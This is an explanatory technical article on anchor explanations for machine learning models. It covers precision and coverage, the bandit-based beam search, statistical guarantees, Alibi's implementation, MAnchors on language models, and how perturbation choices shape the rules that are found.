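# Anchor explanations: what they show about a model, and how to use them for checking and debugging

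## What an anchor explanation is

An anchor explanation, or anchor, is an if-then rule that explains one prediction of a machine learning model. The rule names a few features of the input. When an input has those features, the model almost always gives the same prediction, whatever else the input contains. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an anchor might be "if the review contains the words 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts 'positive'". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) gave the method its standard form in *Anchors*, and researchers still use it widely as a baseline for newer methods.

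Anchors are a type of local explanation. A local explanation covers a single prediction and inputs similar to the one behind it. People use local explanations because a large neural network, or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, can be accurate but too complicated for a person to understand as a whole. A simple model can be trained to imitate the complicated one on all inputs, but the imitation is inaccurate on some of them, and its users cannot tell which.

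### Model, instance and conditions

The model, written f, is a classifier: it takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The person explaining f treats it as a black box, giving it inputs and reading the labels without using its inner workings. The same procedure therefore works on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a commercial system behind a web interface. The instance, written x, is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and f(x) is the label the model gives it.

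A rule, written A, consists of conditions joined by "and". Each condition (papers usually say "predicate") is a statement about an input that is either true or false, such as "the word 'not' is present" or "age is over 37". A(z) equals 1 if the input z meets every condition, and 0 otherwise.

The conditions have to make sense to a person, even when the model's own features do not. The film-review model of Ribeiro and colleagues worked on sentence embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the rules for it mention only words. For an image, the conditions concern patches of similar pixels, and for a row in a table, they concern categories and ranges of numbers. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for a table row as a box around the instance, possibly open on some sides, in which most points share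 the instance's label.

### The "not bad" example

An LSTM, a type of neural network, labels the review "This movie is not bad." as positive. The anchor method finds which words keep the label positive by changing the other words and checking whether the label changes.

The perturbation distribution, written D, determines how the changes are made. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues had D replace words with random others of the same part of speech, favouring words close in meaning, so that the results were coherent sentences of the same length. If D keeps "not" and "bad" fixed, it could produce "That film was not bad" or "This book is not bad". The model labels at least 95% of such sentences positive, so the two words together form an anchor. "Not" would fail on its own because it also appears in "not good", which anchors a negative prediction.

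### Precision, coverage and the threshold

Two numbers describe a rule. The first is its precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big]$$

Here z is an altered input, and D(z|A) is the perturbation distribution restricted to altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 when the model gives z the same label as the instance x, and 0 otherwise. E is the average, so precision is the share of rule-satisfying altered inputs that get the same prediction as x.

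The second number is coverage:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Coverage is the share of all inputs drawn from D to which the rule applies. It is calculated as the average of A(z) over all inputs z drawn from D, where A(z) is 1 if the rule applies to z and 0 if it doesn't.

A rule A is an anchor for an instance x if A(x) = 1, meaning the rule is true of x, and prec(A) ≥ τ, meaning its precision is at least the threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. If several rules meet the threshold, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage. Without that preference, finding an anchor would be trivial, because a rule that repeats every detail of the instance is always perfectly precise but applies to almost nothing else.

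Precision compares the model's predictions with each other and doesn't use the true label, so a wrong prediction can still have a good anchor. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) trained a sentiment model that wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. The anchors method returned a two-word rule for that error, with a precision of 0.94.

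In an invented example, a bank's model predicts "refuse" for a loan applicant with a credit score of 600 and a missed payment in the past year. The candidate rule is that the applicant's credit score is below 620 and they missed at least one payment in the past year. A program draws 1,000 altered applications from D, with different incomes, ages, scores, payment histories and loan amounts. The rule fits 80 of them, and the model predicts "refuse" for 77 of those 80.

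- Coverage is 80 / 1,000 = 8%.
- Precision is 77 / 80 = 96.25%.

The estimate is above the 95% threshold, but 80 is a small sample. A rule with a true precision of only 93% would still keep the prediction in at least 77 of 80 cases about 18% of the time, so the search for anchors has to include a test of whether the sample is large enough. Software usually fixes the features named in the conditions and varies the rest, rather than sampling from D until enough cases happen to meet the conditions.

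Anchors with higher precision tend to have lower coverage. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) includes a toy model small enough to check by hand. It has three features, a, b and c, each 1 or 0, and it predicts "yes" when 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5. Suppose all three features are 1 in the instance, and D produces the eight possible inputs equally often.

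| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| a = 1 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 1 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the first two rules fail and the last two pass, and the third is preferred because it has higher coverage. But "a = 1 and c = 1" has the same coverage and precision as the third rule, so a prediction can have several equally good anchors. A user who sees only the third rule could easily conclude that b matters and c does not.

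The *Anchors* page in the documentation for Alibi, an open-source explanation toolkit, notes that the method can return an empty anchor, a rule with no conditions and a coverage of 1. This happens when the model gives the same label to nearly everything D produces, which is typical of data where one class is rare. High precision alone is therefore weak evidence that a rule's conditions affect the prediction. In a textbook chapter on the method, Goerke and Lang give the example of a model predicting survival on the Titanic, with the anchor "female and first class" at 97% precision and 15% coverage. They read the 97% as meaning that the two conditions are almost exclusively responsible for the outcome. The precision can't support that claim without a figure for how often the model predicts survival when the conditions do not hold.

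Coverage also needs care, because authors measure it against different populations. In the 2018 definition, it is a share of the samples drawn from D. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, count real documents. Their example is a positive restaurant review with the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine", a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, which means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. The coverage could have been quite different if they had counted altered copies of that one review.

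### How anchors differ from LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already published another way of explaining single predictions, called LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME also makes altered versions of the instance and collects the model's predictions for them. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, counting versions closer to the instance more heavily. The output is a short list of features with weights. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, for example, sneezing and headache might get positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one.

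For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. That is accurate for this sentence and its close neighbours, but a reader who applies the weight to a sentence with "not good" will misjudge the model, because there "not" pushes towards a negative label. The explanation doesn't show where the weight stops applying. LIME uses a distance function to define closeness when it fits the explanation, but people cannot be expected to compute that in their heads. An anchor makes the boundary visible, because a rule based on "not" and "bad" applies only to reviews that contain both words.

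A second difficulty with linear explanations is that a faithful one may not exist. The LIME paper acknowledges that this can happen when the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance. A rule can express a combination of words, such as "not" with "bad", without splitting the effect between them.

Unlike LIME, an anchor doesn't attach a number to each feature, so it doesn't show which condition matters more or which features pushed the other way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes LIME as a local linear model and an anchor as a local rule. For an instance close to the model's decision boundary, where almost any change flips the label, the only anchor may be a long list of conditions that few other instances meet. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be the better choice in such cases.

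### From aLIME to anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented the first version of the idea in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a short workshop paper from the same year as LIME. They called their system aLIME, for "anchor LIME". In one example, a model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the person's education stopped at high school or earlier, the model almost always predicted the lower bracket, regardless of the other features.

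The 2016 workshop paper and the 2018 paper defined precision with the same formula but defined coverage differently. In the workshop paper, coverage meant how often people think they can predict the model, and the method looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, on the reasoning that short rules take less effort to use and usually apply more widely. The 2018 paper defined coverage as a property of the rule, the probability cov(A), and made it the quantity to maximise. It also introduced a new search algorithm and a study with human users.

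### Two limits built into the definition

An anchor carries no information about the model's predictions for inputs outside its rule. In the loan example, 920 of the 1,000 altered applications fall outside, and the model may predict "refuse" for all, some or none of them. Its prediction is likewise unknown for a review that lacks either "not" or "bad". Further anchors can cover more inputs. For a model that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will turn out badly, Ribeiro and colleagues report one anchor for "bad loan", a FICO credit score of 649 or less, and another for "good loan", a score from 649 to 699 with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. Together, the two rules still leave out every applicant with a score above 699. They write that such anchors explain the models' behaviour on "part of the input space but not all of it".

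The definition allows exceptions among the inputs that match the rule. A threshold of 0.95 lets the model give a different prediction for up to one in twenty of the altered inputs. Three of the 80 matching loan applications got a different label, and the rule doesn't show what set those three apart. They could be scattered at random, or they could all come from applicants over 70. "Almost always" describes an average over D, so the rule can still be regularly wrong for a small group.

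### Sufficient, but neither necessary nor a cause

In logic, a condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whenever the condition holds. An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for a model's prediction in a looser sense, which allows some exceptions. Watson and colleagues define the probability of sufficiency as the chance of the prediction given the rule, and prove that this equals the anchor's precision. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and they define the probability of necessity as the chance that the rule holds given the prediction.

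The two can differ widely. Suppose the bank's model predicts "refuse" for 400 of the 1,000 altered applications. The rule holds for 77 of those and not for the other 323, so its probability of necessity is 77 / 400, or about 19%. The anchor therefore doesn't show that fixing either the score or the missed payment would lead to approval, though an applicant who hears "you were refused because of your score and a missed payment" will naturally infer that it would. Watson and colleagues describe information about necessity as "entirely lacking" in the method. Mothilal and Tan, who hold that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency, also associate anchors with sufficiency.

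An anchor also doesn't have to name a cause. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan whenever income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Only customers with savings above a million take out a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan, and "has a safety deposit box" is an anchor for approval with no exceptions. But renting a box would not help an applicant get a loan. Savings of 45,001 would secure one at any income, since five times that sum is 225,005.

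The box can pass or fail the precision test depending on how D generates the altered applications. If they preserve the real link between boxes and wealth, the condition has a precision of 1 even for a model that uses only income and savings. If D instead pairs the box with random incomes and savings, the same model may reject many of these applications, and the condition can fail.

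## How an anchor is found

An exact search for the best anchor would compute the precision and coverage of every rule that fits the instance, then return the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches the threshold τ. Outside toy examples, this fails for two reasons.

Each condition is either in the rule or out of it, so an instance with n possible conditions has 2ⁿ possible rules. A table row with 12 columns has 4,096 possible rules, which a computer could work through, but a 30-word review has about 1.07 billion.

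The other obstacle is that a program can only estimate the precision of even one rule from a sample. The true precision is an average over every altered input that the perturbation distribution D can produce, and computing it would take a separate query to the black-box model for each input.

### The relaxed problem

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for enough precision with high probability, instead of with certainty:

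$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is the accepted error rate. A rule's true precision is a fixed number that either reaches 0.95 or doesn't, and only the samples vary. The constraint is therefore best read as a limit on how often the test is wrong. If the test were repeated with new samples each time, a rule with precision below τ should pass in at most a share δ of the tests.

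Estimating coverage has no such constraint, because it takes no queries to the model. By default, Alibi's search code draws 10,000 inputs at the start and counts how many match each rule, according to *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*, a reference page from Seldon, the toolkit's developer. For a rule with 8% coverage, the standard error is then under 0.3 percentage points.

Ribeiro and colleagues' method draws samples only as the search needs them. They also considered generating one very large set of altered inputs in advance and running an existing rule-learning method on it, but rejected this because it would take too many queries, especially for text.

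### Adding one condition at a time

The simplest search is greedy and starts from the empty rule. In each round it forms every rule that adds one condition to the current rule, estimates the precision of each and keeps the most precise. It stops when the current rule passes a test against τ. Like the 2016 workshop version, it aims for a short rule and ignores coverage.

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. A lender's model refuses an application in two cases: the applicant has defaulted before and has no guarantor, or the applicant earns less than $30,000 and wants to borrow more than $20,000. The person explaining the model doesn't know these rules. The instance is a refused applicant who meets all four conditions. D draws the four features independently. Of the altered applications, 10% have a past default, 80% have no guarantor, 40% have a low income and 50% are for a large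 loan.

| Rule | Coverage | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 100% | 0.26 |
| past default | 10% | 0.84 |
| low income | 40% | 0.54 |
| large loan | 50% | 0.45 |
| no guarantor | 80% | 0.28 |

The greedy search picks "past default". In the next round it adds "no guarantor", which brings the precision to 1, and it stops with a rule that covers 8% of applications. It never evaluates "low income and large loan", which is just as short, also has a precision of 1, and covers 20%.

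### Deciding which candidates to sample

The search starts without the precisions in that table and has to estimate them from samples. Giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste queries, because a few dozen are enough to show that "no guarantor" is far from the best. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling an arm means drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and querying the model. The reward is 1 if the label matches the instance's and 0 otherwise. The goal is to identify the best rule, regardless of the total reward collected along the way.

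The algorithm for this is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013). The paper compares "racing" strategies, which sample all surviving candidates equally and drop the losers, with "smart sampling" strategies such as KL-LUCB, which pick the candidates to sample at each step. It finds strong evidence for smart sampling.

KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of each candidate. The bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a true share q fits an observed share p:

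$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose a share p̂ of n samples kept the label. A value q is plausible if n·KL(p̂, q) is no larger than a level β, and the bounds are the smallest and largest plausible values. A higher β gives wider, more cautious bounds.

At each step the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest observed precision and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper bound on its precision. It samples both and updates their bounds. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1−δ, the first candidate's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

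In the lender example, suppose β is 14, a typical value for four candidates, and the observed shares equal the true ones. After 100 samples each, "past default" has a lower bound of 0.60 and "low income" an upper bound of 0.78. The difference of 0.18 is larger than ε, which is set to 0.1, so sampling continues. After 200 samples each, the bounds are 0.68 and 0.72. The difference of 0.04 is now smaller than ε, so "past default" is selected.

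The cost depends on how many candidates there are and how close they come to the best one. Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, give the number of samples for KL-LUCB as roughly a sum over the losing candidates of

$$\frac{1}{D^*}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta D^*}$$

where K is the number of candidates and D\* is the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily samples tell two shares apart. For true precisions of 0.95 and 0.70, 1/D\* is about 15. For 0.95 and 0.90 it is about 215, or 14 times as much. Each extra candidate adds a term to the sum and also raises K in the others, so with similar gaps the total grows slightly faster than the number of candidates.

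The tolerance reduces the computation needed to compare candidates with similar precision, because the search doesn't have to distinguish two that are within 0.1 of each other. But the search can then choose a candidate with a true precision of 0.87 over one with 0.96. The chosen candidate would fail the test against τ, and the search would add a condition that the better candidate didn't need.

### Keeping several rules with beam search

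A greedy search can't undo a poor choice, so the published method uses beam search, which keeps B rules from each round instead of one. It extends each rule by every unused condition, then uses a version of KL-LUCB that returns several candidates to pick the B most precise results. Ribeiro and colleagues set B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and left studying the effect of these settings to future work.

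With B = 2, the lender search keeps "past default" and "low income" after the first round. "Large loan" is only 0.09 behind "low income", which is within the tolerance, so some runs would keep it instead. Either leads to the same pair. The second round has five candidates:

| Rule | Coverage | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| past default, no guarantor | 8% | 1.00 |
| low income, large loan | 20% | 1.00 |
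| past default, low income | 4% | 0.90 |
| past default, large loan | 5% | 0.88 |
| low income, no guarantor | 32% | 0.55 |

The search keeps the two rules with a precision of 1, which both pass the test against τ, and records the one with 20% coverage as the best anchor so far. In the third round it extends both rules. Adding a condition can't increase coverage, so the search discards any candidate that doesn't cover more than 20%. The extension with the highest coverage, "low income, large loan, no guarantor", covers 16%, so no candidates remain. The search stops and returns "low income and large loan" after estimating the precision of nine of the 16 possible rules.

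The reduction is much larger for long inputs. For a 30-word review, the search runs at most 30 rounds of 300 candidates, so it considers at most 9,000 of the 1.07 billion possible rules. But it can miss the anchor with the largest coverage, because it may drop two conditions that look weak separately before trying them together. Ribeiro and colleagues say only that beam search is more likely than the greedy version to find an anchor with high coverage.

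Alibi's default beam size is 1, which makes the search greedy. In the lender example, a user who keeps the default would get the 8% anchor.

The search always ends, because it eventually runs out of conditions to add. In principle, it can find an anchor whenever the conditions can single out the instance, since a rule that repeats every detail of the instance is an anchor. For tables, the conditions may be too coarse to do this, because software usually sorts numbers into bins. A condition might be "age is over 28 and at most 37", and the model may give different predictions for a 29-year-old and a 36-year-old. There may then be no rule that reaches the threshold, according to Alibi's *Anchors* page. Alibi still returns the most precise rule it kept, with a warning and a marker that the search failed. Anyone who runs it on thousands of instances should check that marker before calling the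 results anchors.

### How many samples a rule needs to pass

After KL-LUCB selects the top rules, the search checks whether their precision reaches τ. In the published version, a rule passes once the lower bound on its precision is above τ and fails once the upper bound is below τ. The program keeps sampling until one of these happens.

The number of samples follows from the Chernoff bound. If a rule's true precision is τ or less, the probability that at least a share p̂ of n samples keep the label is at most exp(−n·KL(p̂, τ)), for any p̂ above τ. The test needs this probability to be no more than δ, which gives

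$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, \tau) \ \ge\ \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 3.0. If all the samples agree, KL(1, 0.95) is ln(1/0.95), or 0.0513, so the number of samples is 3.0 / 0.0513, or about 59. If 98% agree, the divergence falls to 0.0121 and the number of samples rises to 247.

| Share of samples that keep the label | Samples needed at τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
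| 100% | 59 |
| 98% | 247 |
| 97% | 614 |
| 96% | 2,659 |

In the earlier loan example, 77 of 80 gives an n·KL of 0.14, far below 3.0. At that share, the rule would need about 1,670 samples to pass.

These figures would be worse with a cruder bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, requires 600 unanimous samples where the Chernoff bound requires 59. Mankoff and colleagues note that, for bandits in general, KL-based bounds help most when the true shares are close to 0 or 1, because the variance there is small. This applies to anchors, whose precision is always close to 1.

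The level ln(1/δ) is right for one test of one rule on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. KL-LUCB compares many candidates and checks its bounds after every batch, so it needs a stricter level. Seldon's code takes the formula and its constants from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan:

$$\beta = \ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta} + \ln\ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

K is again the number of candidates, and t is the number of steps the bandit has taken so far. With four candidates at the third step, β is 14.0, compared with 3.0 for the single test. With β at 14.0, a rule would need 274 unanimous samples, instead of 59, for its lower bound to exceed 0.95.

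K is in the formula because each extra candidate is another chance for a misleading sample. The formula includes t because someone who checks after every batch and stops at the first favourable result will be fooled more often than someone who checks once. Mankoff and colleagues call a bound that holds at all looks together an "anytime" bound, and they prove a tighter one for outcomes between 0 and 1, which grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of samples. They built it for the *New Yorker*'s caption contest, where the arms are about 5,000 cartoon captions a week.

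### What the error rate covers

Setting δ to 0.05 doesn't establish that the anchor shown has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, though a user will probably assume it does.

The 2018 paper states its precision constraint for a single rule and its KL-LUCB guarantee for a single round. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the greedy search as near-optimal with high probability "for each step". The pseudocode uses the same δ to test every rule that survives a round. The paper does not combine these separate error probabilities into one for the whole search.

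This matters more when many rules lie just below the threshold. A rule with a true precision of 0.80 has about a two-in-a-million chance of producing 59 unanimous samples, so testing a thousand of them adds little risk. Rules at 0.94 pass by luck far more often. If a search tested 20 rules that each had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass in 64% of searches. The preference for coverage makes the problem worse because less precise rules tend to apply more widely. A rule that passes by luck is therefore more likely to have higher coverage than the rules that do meet the threshold, and to be chosen as the final answer.

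Seldon's code departs from the paper in ways that change what δ means. For the rules that survive a round, it uses the level

$$\ln\frac{1+(B-1)\,n}{\delta}$$

where n is the number of features. With B = 10 and 30 features this is 8.6 instead of 3.0, a partial correction for the number of candidates. The formula has no term for the number of rounds or for repeated looks at the same rule. At the default beam size of 1, the correction disappears and the level is back at ln(1/δ). The samples that helped a rule win the bandit contest also count in its test, so a rule that won by luck takes its luck along.

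The larger departure is that Alibi allows a margin of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.95, it accepts a rule if the observed share is at least 0.95 and the lower bound is above 0.90. With this margin, a rule with an observed share of 96% passes after 119 samples instead of 2,659. But the confidence statement then applies to a precision of 0.90, even though the user asked for 0.95.

For example, a rule with a true precision of 0.93 should fail. If it enters the test with 100 samples at the default settings, it passes at once with three or fewer disagreements. With six or more, the share of samples that agree is below 0.95, and the rule fails. With four or five, the code draws another 100 samples, and the rule passes if there are ten or fewer disagreements in total. Under the binomial distribution, the rule has a 7.4% chance of passing at the first look and a 7.7% chance of passing at the second,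 or about 15% altogether. This is three times the δ that the user chose, and it covers only one rule, with no allowance for the other candidates.

These problems are easy to fix. To cover all 9,000 candidates of the 30-word review in one guarantee, the program can replace ln(1/δ) with ln(9,000/δ). This raises the unanimous sample from 59 to 236, provided that the program tests each rule once at a fixed sample size. Another fix, which takes fewer queries, is to leave the search unchanged and test only the anchor it returns, on new samples not used in the search. Because this tests one rule once, δ has the meaning the user expected. For a unanimous rule, the test takes 59 more queries.

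### Running time and MAnchors

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Nearly all the work is querying the model, so the time depends on how fast the model makes predictions. They warned that KL-LUCB can occasionally need very many samples to separate two candidates, and suggested raising ε, raising δ or capping the number of samples.

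Language models have made the problem more pressing. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) timed the standard method on the open-weight language model Llama 3 8B as it labelled film-review sentences positive or negative. Finding an anchor took 513 seconds on average. At that rate, explaining the paper's 2,100 test sentences one after another would take about 300 hours.

MAnchors reuses work from earlier explanations. The standard search begins with a broad, imprecise rule and narrows it, and this broad stage is often much the same for similar inputs. MAnchors stores each instance it has explained, along with an intermediate rule from the search that had reached a precision of 0.8. For a new instance, it looks up the most similar stored one. If none is similar enough, it runs the standard search and stores the result.

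If there is a match, MAnchors adapts the stored rule in two steps. It first replaces each condition with the closest one in the new instance. For example, a rule containing "best", from a sentence praising the best film ever, might become a rule containing "nice" for a sentence about someone who was nice. It then adds conditions with KL-LUCB, as usual, until the rule meets the 0.95 precision threshold. This saves computation because the search skips its early rounds.

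| Model and task | Standard search | MAnchors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 8.74× |
| Gemma 2 2B, film reviews | 270 s | 59 s | 4.56× |
| Gemma 2 2B, news topics | 259 s | 89 s | 2.91× |
| Random forest, income | 8.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.11× |
| YOLOv8, images | 61 s | 32 s | 1.92× |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 s | 19 s | 1.69× |

On Llama, MAnchors needed 87% fewer samples. For models other than language models, the reduction was between 32% and 54%, and the speed-up was about twofold or less. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to query time. When a model runs quickly, sampling takes up less of the total time, so reducing it saves less. The savings are also smaller on small test sets, because the memory starts empty and needs up to about 100 inputs per category to become useful.

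Reusing stored rules makes the anchors slightly worse. On Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. For Gemma on film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of almost a quarter, which is more than the "modest" change Yu and colleagues describe. This happens because the matching is imperfect, so a stored rule can include conditions that suit the old instance better than the new one, and the search then has to add others to recover the precision. Reusing rules is probably still worthwhile for someone who wants to explain thousands of a language model's predictions.

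Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ = 0.6, which they call the default of the anchors method, although the 2018 paper used 0.05. If δ is read literally as an error rate, 0.6 would let a rule pass after ten unanimous samples instead of the 59 needed at 0.05. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but the times in the table may not hold at a stricter setting.

Yu and colleagues describe a faster method, published in 2024 by Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, for combining anchors from a whole dataset into an overall description of the model. It relaxes the precision requirement and skips some inputs, so it doesn't make any single explanation faster.

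### Why two runs can give different anchors

The search draws random samples, so running it twice on the same model and instance can produce two different anchors. The difference is harmless if both anchors have the same precision and coverage, as in the three-feature toy model of the previous section.

Rules close to the threshold cause more trouble. A rule with a true precision of 0.96 is an anchor, but it passes the Alibi test described above only 73% of the time when the test starts from 100 samples. In the other 27%, its observed share is below 0.95 at one of the looks, and the code drops it immediately. The code can give such rules more samples, but at a threshold of 0.95 it does so only if the upper bound is at least 1, which is impossible for a rule with any disagreements. Two independent runs would therefore reach different verdicts on this rule about 39% of the time. In the run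 that rejects it, the search usually adds another condition, and the user gets a longer anchor with lower coverage and no sign that the shorter one was good enough.

The bandit's tolerance, ε, also makes results vary between runs. With ε at 0.1, two runs can keep different candidates in an early round, and later rounds build on whichever candidates were kept. A wider beam reduces this effect because more of the close candidates survive. With the default beam of 1, a single chance difference early on can determine the rest of the search.

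MAnchors adds another source of variation. Its starting rule depends on what is in memory, so the anchor for a loan applicant can change with the applicants the program explained earlier. Yu and colleagues used one shuffled order and one random seed, so their confidence intervals measure the spread across inputs, not how much the anchor for one input would vary.

Running the search several times with different random seeds shows how much the anchor varies. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable but hides this variation. If every run returns "low income and large loan", the user can trust that the search has settled. If the conditions keep changing, the anchors may all be valid, but the user would be wrong to read any one of them as the reason for the prediction.

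## How the altered inputs shape the anchor

An anchor's precision is an average over altered inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution D. The anchor therefore describes the model's behaviour on D, and changing D can change the anchor even if the model and instance stay the same.

The three-feature model from the first section predicts "yes" when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. When each feature is independently 1 in half of the altered inputs, the rule "a = 1" has a precision of 0.75, so the anchor needs a second condition. If b and c are instead each 1 in 80% of the altered inputs, still independently, both are 0 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. With a fixed at 1, the model predicts "no" only in those cases, so the precision of "a = 1" rises to 0.96 and the rule becomes an anchor by itself.

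Most users don't choose D deliberately. They get whatever recipe their software applies to tables, images or text by default.

### Tables: real rows with some columns overwritten

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues build each altered input by fixing the columns named in the rule and taking all the others from one randomly chosen row of a validation dataset. The borrowed columns are consistent with each other because they describe one real person, but they may not be consistent with the fixed columns. A test of the rule "age is under 20" can produce a teenager with a pension and grandchildren. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the rule's precision.

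Under this recipe, the safety deposit box from the first section fails as an anchor unless nearly all customers qualify for a loan. That is the right result for someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but it rejects a rule that would never have been wrong for predicting decisions about real customers.

The ranges for numbers cause a separate problem. Alibi's *Anchors* page describes cutting each numerical column at its quantiles, for example into four ranges with equal numbers of rows. These cuts depend on the data, not the model. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, and the cuts fall at $30,000, $45,000 and $70,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 falls in the $45,000 to $70,000 range. If incomes within that range are evenly spread, the model approves only 80% of the altered applicants, so the income condition isn't precise enough to be an anchor.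 Adding conditions on other columns won't help, because the model doesn't use them. An applicant who earns $80,000 gets a perfect anchor, "income is over $70,000", but it makes the model's cutoff look $20,000 too high.

Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020), in *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, choose the cuts with the minimum description length principle, to find the smallest number of ranges that separates rows of different classes. In the example, this would put a cut close to $50,000, and both applicants would get a short and accurate anchor. But the standard form of this technique examines one column at a time, so it can miss a boundary that matters only in combination with another column. If a model approves small loans for the young and large loans for the old, there may be no useful cut in either age or loan size alone.

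Another fix is to avoid preset ranges. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) starts from the "same decision probability", the chance that a prediction stays the same when some features keep their values and the rest vary. It estimates this probability with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and takes the ranges for the final rule from the splits in those trees. The estimate approaches the true probability as the data grows. The method also works for models that predict a number, such as a house price, even though two such predictions are almost never exactly equal. It is mainly useful for data that suits tree-based models, which in practice means tables.

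### Images: what fills the gaps

For an image, the program keeps the segments (patches of similar pixels) named in the rule unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues cover the rest with another picture, and they admit that the results are quite unrealistic, with parts of a beagle appearing underwater or in the sky. Alibi can do the same, or it can fill each missing segment with that segment's average colour.

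How the program fills the missing segments can change the anchor. For example, a model might predict "cow" when an image shows a cow's head against a mostly green background. If the program fills the missing segments with their average colour, the grass loses its texture but stays green. The model keeps predicting "cow", so the head alone is an anchor. If the program lays a picture of a beach over the missing segments instead, the green disappears, and the anchor has to include some grass. A user who sees only the first anchor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the background.

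The segments also limit what a rule can express. If one segment contains both an ear and a patch of grass, no rule can separate them. Alibi's documentation recommends tuning the segmentation for this reason.

### Text: three ways to replace a word

Alibi offers three recipes for text. Each one leaves the words in the rule alone and replaces a random selection of the others. For the sentence "This is a good book", they might produce the following:

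| Replacement | Possible altered sentence |
|---|---|
| The token "UNK", for "unknown" | UNK is a good UNK |
| A similar word with the same part of speech | That is a nice novel |
| A word suggested by a language model | This was a good idea |

Suppose a simple model labels a sentence positive if it contains "good" or another word of praise. If the program replaces words with "UNK", half of the altered sentences lose "good" and become negative. The rule with no conditions then has a precision of 0.5, and the anchor is "good". If the program uses similar words instead, and 19 of the 20 possible replacements for "good" are also words of praise, the precision of that rule rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, so the program can return an empty anchor. Neither result is wrong, because "UNK" tests whether the label stays the same when the word is removed, while similar words test whether it stays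 the same when the wording changes.

A language model usually produces more natural sentences. Alibi can have the model fill all the gaps in one pass, which is quick, but the model then chooses each word independently, so two replacements may not fit together. The model can also fill the gaps one at a time, taking the earlier replacements into account, but this is much slower. To save time, Alibi can generate several altered sentences from one pattern of gaps, though the sentences are then less varied.

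The 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but Lopardo and colleagues found that its authors' package does not include that option. The package replaces words with "UNK" by default and offers a language model, BERT, as the alternative. It therefore computes anchors for a different D from the one in the paper.

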